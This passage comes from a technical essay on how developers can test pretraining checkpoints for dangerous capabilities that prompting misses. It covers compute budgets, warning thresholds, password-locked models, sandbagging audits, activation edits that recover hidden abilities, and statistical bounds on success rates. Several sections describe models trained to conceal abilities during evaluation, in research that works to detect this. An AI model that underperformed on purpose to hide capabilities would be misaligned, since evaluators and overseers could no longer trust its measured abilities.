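A tester can use the methods in sequence by cooling a branch, fine-tuning it and then running RL. Testing after each stage shows how much that stage added. For instance, if a cooled and fine-tuned model goes from 5% to 30% after RL, testing only before RL would have missed most of its final performance.

However, cooling before fine-tuning may lower the final score. When Yano and colleagues fine-tuned the models from their second stage of training on richer data, the cooled versions lost their lead and finished behind the constant-rate versions, by 0.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.5 points at 8 billion. This is another reason to fine-tune copies of both the cooled and the original weights.

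Averaging checkpoints can replace some of the cooldowns. In NVIDIA's experiments with a smaller model, averages that imitated a cooldown of about 500 billion tokens did better than real cooldowns, but those that imitated 1 trillion or more did not. *WSM* found that averaging over a longer stretch of training, and saving checkpoints more often within it, tended to improve results. Extra checkpoints take up storage, so a developer has to plan for them before the run starts.

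### Spending a limited budget

The best first steps take almost no compute, as the switch away from JSON in the agent tests showed. After checking the format, a tester should try more attempts and averaged weights, then a short fine-tune. If the subject has a grader but no good example answers, a short RL run can sensibly replace the fine-tune. Cooldowns and long RL runs can wait until the results of these tests justify them.

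Cheap tests also need checking, because errors in the testing can look like real failures by the model. One model scored zero when Yu and colleagues overloaded the service running their models, but 34.7% on a clean rerun. They also audited 1,682 software questions from APTBench, the set of static questions built from agent trajectories, and judged that 43% had no uniquely correct answer. The average APTBench score still ranked their ten models fairly well, so such questions may be good enough for spotting a trend but not for ruling out a capability.

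For the ten-trillion-token run, a cheap set of tests might include:

- question tests and agent tests on both the original and averaged weights
- one short fine-tune, followed by the same tests

Doing this at all ten checkpoints would take as much compute as pretraining on about 65 billion tokens, or 0.65% of the run. A thorough set at one checkpoint might consist of a 50-billion-token cooldown, 18 short fine-tunes from the cooled weights and 18 from the original weights, three long RL runs, and an agent test for every fine-tuned or RL-trained copy. That would take the equivalent of about 270 billion tokens, or 2.7% of the run.

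Running the thorough tests at every checkpoint would take 27% of the training run's compute. Running the low-compute tests at every checkpoint and the thorough tests at only two would take about 6%. This difference is the main argument for a warning level, a score on the low-compute tests that triggers the thorough ones. A tester can also use easier versions of the dangerous task, which a model should pass before it passes the real one.

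The warning level for a prompted test has to allow for the capability that prompting misses. If a fine-tuned score of 50% would require stronger security, and prompting might show only 38% of that score, the prompted warning level should be no higher than 19%. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which scored zero in an ordinary scaffold, would still not trigger the warning. The developer therefore needs a second trigger that does not depend on the model operating tools, such as the probability of decisive actions, and should schedule at least one thorough test whether or not a warning occurs.

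Thorough tests also take time. If the main run lasts 100 days and the developer has spare computing power equal to a fifth of the main cluster's, the 270-billion-token set will take about two weeks. In that time, the main run will train on another 1.35 trillion tokens and pass the next planned checkpoint. The developer must either set the warning level low enough to allow for this delay or pause the run until the results arrive.

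## How can one estimate the capability that every test has missed?

A single success shows that a checkpoint has an ability, but proving that it lacks one would require trying every prompt, scaffold and fine-tune that anyone might use, including those not yet invented. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task. It aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach, but does not specify how much effort a tester needs to make.

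A test can support a narrow claim, such as that the success rate is below 1% with a given prompt, training set and amount of compute. It is harder to estimate how much higher the score might go under other conditions. Researchers have done this by hiding a known ability in a model and trying to recover it, and by comparing weak and strong elicitation of the same model. Testers can also measure how the score changes with more elicitation effort, and calculate how common successes could be even if none appeared in the test.

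### Hiding a known ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made models whose hidden ability they could measure. The method works as follows:

1. Collect good answers to a set of problems, and poor answers from a much weaker model.
2. Train a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weaker model otherwise.
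3. Try to bring out the good answers without using the password.
4. Compare the result with the model's score when it has the password.

The comparison gives a recovery rate:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 40% after elicitation, the recovery is 30/40, or 75%.

The researchers locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

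Fine-tuning on one kind of problem usually unlocked others too. Examples from one category of mathematics restored performance in the rest, and training also transferred between programming and mathematics. This generally held even when each subject had its own password, although results varied by subject on MMLU.

RL was less dependable. One method sampled 640 answers from the locked model, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics because the weak model that the locked one imitated was so bad at it that there were few correct answers to reinforce. A base checkpoint that rarely succeeds would have the same problem.

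### Later tests with hidden abilities

Hofstätter and colleagues extended this approach in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a benchmark that compares elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes the benchmark as using password-locked models and models with circuit breaking, which disrupts internal processing. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, failed.

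Le and colleagues found that a different kind of edit succeeds. Let h be the model's internal activity at one layer, and let v be the direction (of length 1) in which that activity differs between the locked and unlocked states. The edit is

new h = h − (h·v)v + t*v

where h·v is the activity's position along v, and t* is its usual position when the model answers properly. Applied at a few layers, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning.

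In one model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit covered roughly 61% of the distance between them, then rose steeply. Moving the position to zero covered only 29% of the distance and recovered about a quarter of the hidden performance. The right elicitation method can therefore appear to have little effect if it is applied too weakly.

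The edit would be hard to use on a base checkpoint because the tester needs a few examples of the model's internal activity from when it is performing well. The edit failed on circuit-broken models. The direction v differed between abilities hidden by prompts, by fine-tuning and by RL, so success with one kind of hidden ability doesn't guarantee success with another. New methods still need to outperform supervised fine-tuning, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses as a strong baseline.

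In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested larger models built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. Prompting did not reliably expose sandbagging, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task removed it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not remove it, so a helpful-only snapshot could still score below its ability.

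Their results also show that fine-tuning can raise a model's score above what the password unlocks. On a set of hacking challenges, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, while fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of about 270% by the formula above. Some models without a password lock also improved, two of them by 10 points. Those gains are ordinary under-elicitation, which is what a tester of base checkpoints is looking for. They may be slightly too high, because the researchers kept whichever training epoch gave the best score.

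Transfer between tasks was less reliable than in the 2024 study. Fine-tuning on one task helped on others when a model had hidden its ability broadly, but when a model had hidden only its hacking ability, fine-tuning on other tasks did not bring it back. A tester therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on harmless questions will bring out a hazardous skill.

### Is a locked ability like one that was never brought out?

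A locked model has learned to perform badly under certain conditions, while a base checkpoint may never have learned to use what it knows. The locked ability is likely to be easier to recover, partly because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their models to perform well on the task before or during locking, which made good answers unusually prominent. They warn that overcoming natural elicitation failures may take many more examples. In two of their four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved the scores, which suggests that almost any further training can partly restore a locked ability.

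The amount of data needed to unlock an ability also depends on when the model learned to hide it. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, those that had learned the locked behaviour from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning. An ability that has been difficult to reach throughout pretraining may be more like one locked from the start, although the experiment used only a toy task of combining simple functions.

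In other ways, a base checkpoint's capabilities should be easier to draw out than those of a model trained to fail. Circuit breaking can make a model resist methods that would work well on a cooperative one. A base checkpoint has had no such training, and a change of format alone can make a large difference, as the switch away from JSON did in the ASAP agent tests.

A locked-model test is better at exposing a poor elicitation method than at proving a good one. If a fine-tuning recipe recovers only half of a planted ability, a tester should not trust a low score from that recipe on a real checkpoint. Full recovery is much weaker evidence that the recipe is good, because the real ability may be less prominent than the planted one and may need several skills that the model has never practised together.

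Planting the ability during pretraining would match a base checkpoint more closely. A developer could invent a harmless field of chemistry, write a few thousand ordinary documents about it, none in question-and-answer form, and mix them into a branch of the training run. The developer could then test whether each elicitation method recovers the facts, and whether the model can combine them to solve new problems. Varying the number of documents would show how often a topic must appear before the usual tests detect the model's knowledge of it. This approach would still leave out agent skills, which are much harder to plant in a controlled way.

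### Re-testing old checkpoints with newer methods

A developer that keeps its old checkpoints can measure how much its original tests missed. When a better scaffold or training recipe appears, the developer applies it to the same weights and subtracts the original score from the new one. The new test should use fresh questions, since researchers may have used the old ones to develop the newer method. The developer should also keep any training within a stated budget, so that little of the difference comes from capabilities the training added.

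METR (2024) made a comparison close to this with GPT-4. It tested the base model and two later versions from OpenAI on 195 agent tasks, using the same simple scaffold. The base model, given an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 version, after OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

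The prompted base model therefore showed about a sixth of what it could do after post-training. METR spent only a day or two on its prompt for the base model and thinks a better one would have narrowed the gap. The way it chose tasks may also have exaggerated the differences between versions. Running the GPT-4 base model in ASAP would help show how much capability METR's 2024 prompt missed, though GPT-4 had a shorter context window than the models ASAP was built for.

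An earlier review covered more methods but ran no experiments. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each technique:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute the developer would have needed to reach the same score without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

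| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many tests | none |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% |
| OpenAI's post-training for InstructGPT | more than 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.31% |

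Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed helped more than a fivefold increase in compute would. They had little confidence in the individual figures, many of which are only lower bounds, and did not know how far the gains from combined techniques add up. The last row is the most relevant to base checkpoints. The same post-training could help as much as thousands of times more compute on one kind of test and not at all on another, so no single figure describes how much a base model's score understates its ability.

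More recent comparisons mostly cover finished models in different scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on software tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, and GPT-4o from 23.2% to 38.8%. For both models, the lowest score was about 60% of the highest. The range was much narrower for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, at 73.2% to 77.6%, though that comparison mixes two models. Newer assistants may depend less on the scaffold because developers train them heavily to use tools. A raw checkpoint has had no such training, so its scores probably vary more.

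The best scaffold overall can still miss tasks that others solve. In *ReCreate* (2026), five scaffolds running the same model solved 184 software problems between them. The best one solved 147, and all five solved 52. *ReCreate* attributes the 37 problems that the best scaffold missed to that scaffold's limits. Some of the misses may instead be due to chance, because the five scaffolds together gave the model five attempts at each problem, while the best one gave it a single attempt. Running the best scaffold five times would help separate these explanations.

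A developer could use the shortfalls measured in earlier training runs to predict the next one, but it would need many runs. If it has measured the shortfall in n runs and has no reason to expect the next run to be different, the chance that the next shortfall exceeds all the earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). That chance is 20% with four earlier runs and 5% with 19. Ten checkpoints from a single run don't count as ten runs, because they share the same data and design. Any change in the pretraining mixture, such as adding agent records, also weakens the assumption that the next run will resemble the earlier ones.

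Even a careful re-test gives only a minimum estimate of what the original test missed, because better methods may appear later. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers mostly don't test versions with task-specific fine-tuning. If so, their tests could miss a lot of capability that existing methods would reveal.

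### Does the score level off with more effort?

A tester can repeat a test with more attempts, more fine-tuning examples or more RL steps, and plot the score against the effort. If the score is still rising at the end of this effort curve, the test stopped too early. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can mislead in several ways.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, capped each attempt at 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. They replaced old parts of the record with summaries so that the model could keep working. The model could submit many answers, and in one version of the test it was told whether each was correct.

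Scores on some benchmarks, including cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, kept rising well past the budgets testers usually allow. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget could miss more as models improve. The researchers warn that scores may also level off because of a time limit or a cap on the number of turns. All of their models had been post-trained, whereas a base checkpoint with a short context window might gain nothing from a larger budget simply because it can't keep track of the work.

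The quality of the training examples can also limit how much capability fine-tuning recovers. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, the models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their password scores, and more examples did not close the gap. Someone who didn't know the password scores might have mistaken this plateau for the models' true limit.

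A plateau is especially misleading when a task needs several skills at once. For example, an attack may require the agent to find a weakness, write a program to exploit it, and operate its tools without a fatal error. If the three steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The figures below are invented.

| Training | Find the weakness | Write the exploit | Operate the tools | Whole task |
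|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Examples of exploits | 50% | 95% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Practice with tools | 50% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Both | 50% | 95% | 60% | 28.5% |

A test of 100 attempts would usually produce no successes in either of the first two rows. The tester could add thousands more examples of exploits and still see a flat curve, even though brief practice with tools would raise the success rate sixtyfold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's score of zero in an ordinary scaffold may be a real case of this.

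Testing each step separately helps show which one is holding the score down. The tester can also change two kinds of effort together, for example by adding tool practice once more exploit examples have stopped helping. If the plateau persists after several such changes, that is fairly good evidence of a limit, though the missing skill may still be one the tester didn't think of.

### How common can success be if none appears?

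Suppose that a checkpoint fails all n attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With 100 failures and no successes, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. At that rate, someone who makes eight attempts has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies the 3/n rule to other numbers of attempts.

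| Failed attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 8 tries at that rate | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 22% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 8% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 26% |

These are the highest rates consistent with the test at this level of confidence, and the real rate may be far lower. Whether the bound is low enough depends on the attacker. To rule out success within 1,000 attempts that the attacker can check, a tester needs far more than 1,000 failures.

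When the tester knows a correct answer, the probability the model assigns to it is a lower bound on the model's chance of producing some correct answer by ordinary sampling. If that probability is one in a million and 10,000 attempts have all failed, the two results together would place the success rate between 0.0001% and about 0.03%. The lower bound is useful mainly for short answers.

The calculation also depends on how the tester spreads the attempts. If a checkpoint fails one task 100 times, the tester can put an upper bound on its success rate at that task. If it instead fails 100 different tasks once each, the tester can bound only its average success rate across similar tasks, and the checkpoint might still be able to solve 3% of them every time.

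Testers sometimes keep adding attempts until the result looks safe. The example evaluation protocol from METR (2024) allows them to repeat all the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the danger threshold, but requires a correction for stopping early. Without that correction, each extra look at the results raises the chance that the interval falls below the threshold by luck. If the testers give up before the interval lies below the threshold, the protocol treats the model as above it.

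More seriously, the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Even 10,000 failures in a scaffold that can't parse the checkpoint's commands set no limit on the checkpoint's success rate in a scaffold that can. Before calculating a bound, a tester should confirm that the checkpoint succeeds on easier tasks of the same kind in the same setup.

### Adding a safety margin

Since every test may miss some capability, a developer can act at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this gap a "safety buffer". METR's protocol similarly adjusts the measured score for further training and elicitation before comparing it with a threshold.

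The main argument for a margin is that missing a dangerous ability is much worse than thoroughly testing a harmless checkpoint. If a checkpoint crosses the lower threshold but turns out to be harmless, the developer has wasted a set of thorough tests, which might use 2.7% as much compute as the training run. If the developer misses a dangerous ability, someone could steal poorly protected weights. Suppose the theft would be as great a loss as ten training runs. The thorough tests would then be worth doing if they had more than a 0.27% chance of preventing it. A rough margin can therefore be sensible even when nobody can justify its exact size.

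The argument against relying on a margin added to the measured score is that nobody has measured how large it should be for a base checkpoint. The increases reported so far range from about a tenth, for the strongest model that received the short fine-tune in the ASAP study, to sixfold for GPT-4. A percentage margin also leaves a score of zero unchanged, and Nemotron-3-Super's base model scored zero before its fine-tune. Adding the 53 points that model later gained to every score would cover its case, but it would also put every checkpoint above a danger threshold of 50%, for example, including a checkpoint that could do nothing.

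Measuring the margin in compute avoids the problem with zero scores. If a developer forecasts that a model will become dangerous with ten times the checkpoint's compute, and better elicitation may improve performance as much as 20 times the compute would, the developer should treat the checkpoint as possibly dangerous already. However, the forecast has to be based on models with similar post-training. The factor of 20 is also hard to defend, because the estimates of Davidson and colleagues vary widely between tests.

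METR's guide to its evaluations says that its measurements allow only "very approximate estimates" of performance after more elicitation, and the protocol offers no general rule for turning scores into precautions. In the protocol's one, deliberately cautious example, METR thought in 2024 that a substantial risk of catastrophe was unlikely if a model's score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. But METR expects testers to have worked on fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds first. A raw base checkpoint could score below one hour just because it can't use the tools.

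A developer under commercial pressure could also reduce an unmeasured margin from 30 points to 10, and outsiders would have no data to dispute the change. Publishing the results of re-tests on old checkpoints would give them some data. Until such results exist for base checkpoints, a developer can reasonably use a generous margin to decide when to run more thorough tests, but should not treat a score below the margin as evidence that the checkpoint is safe.
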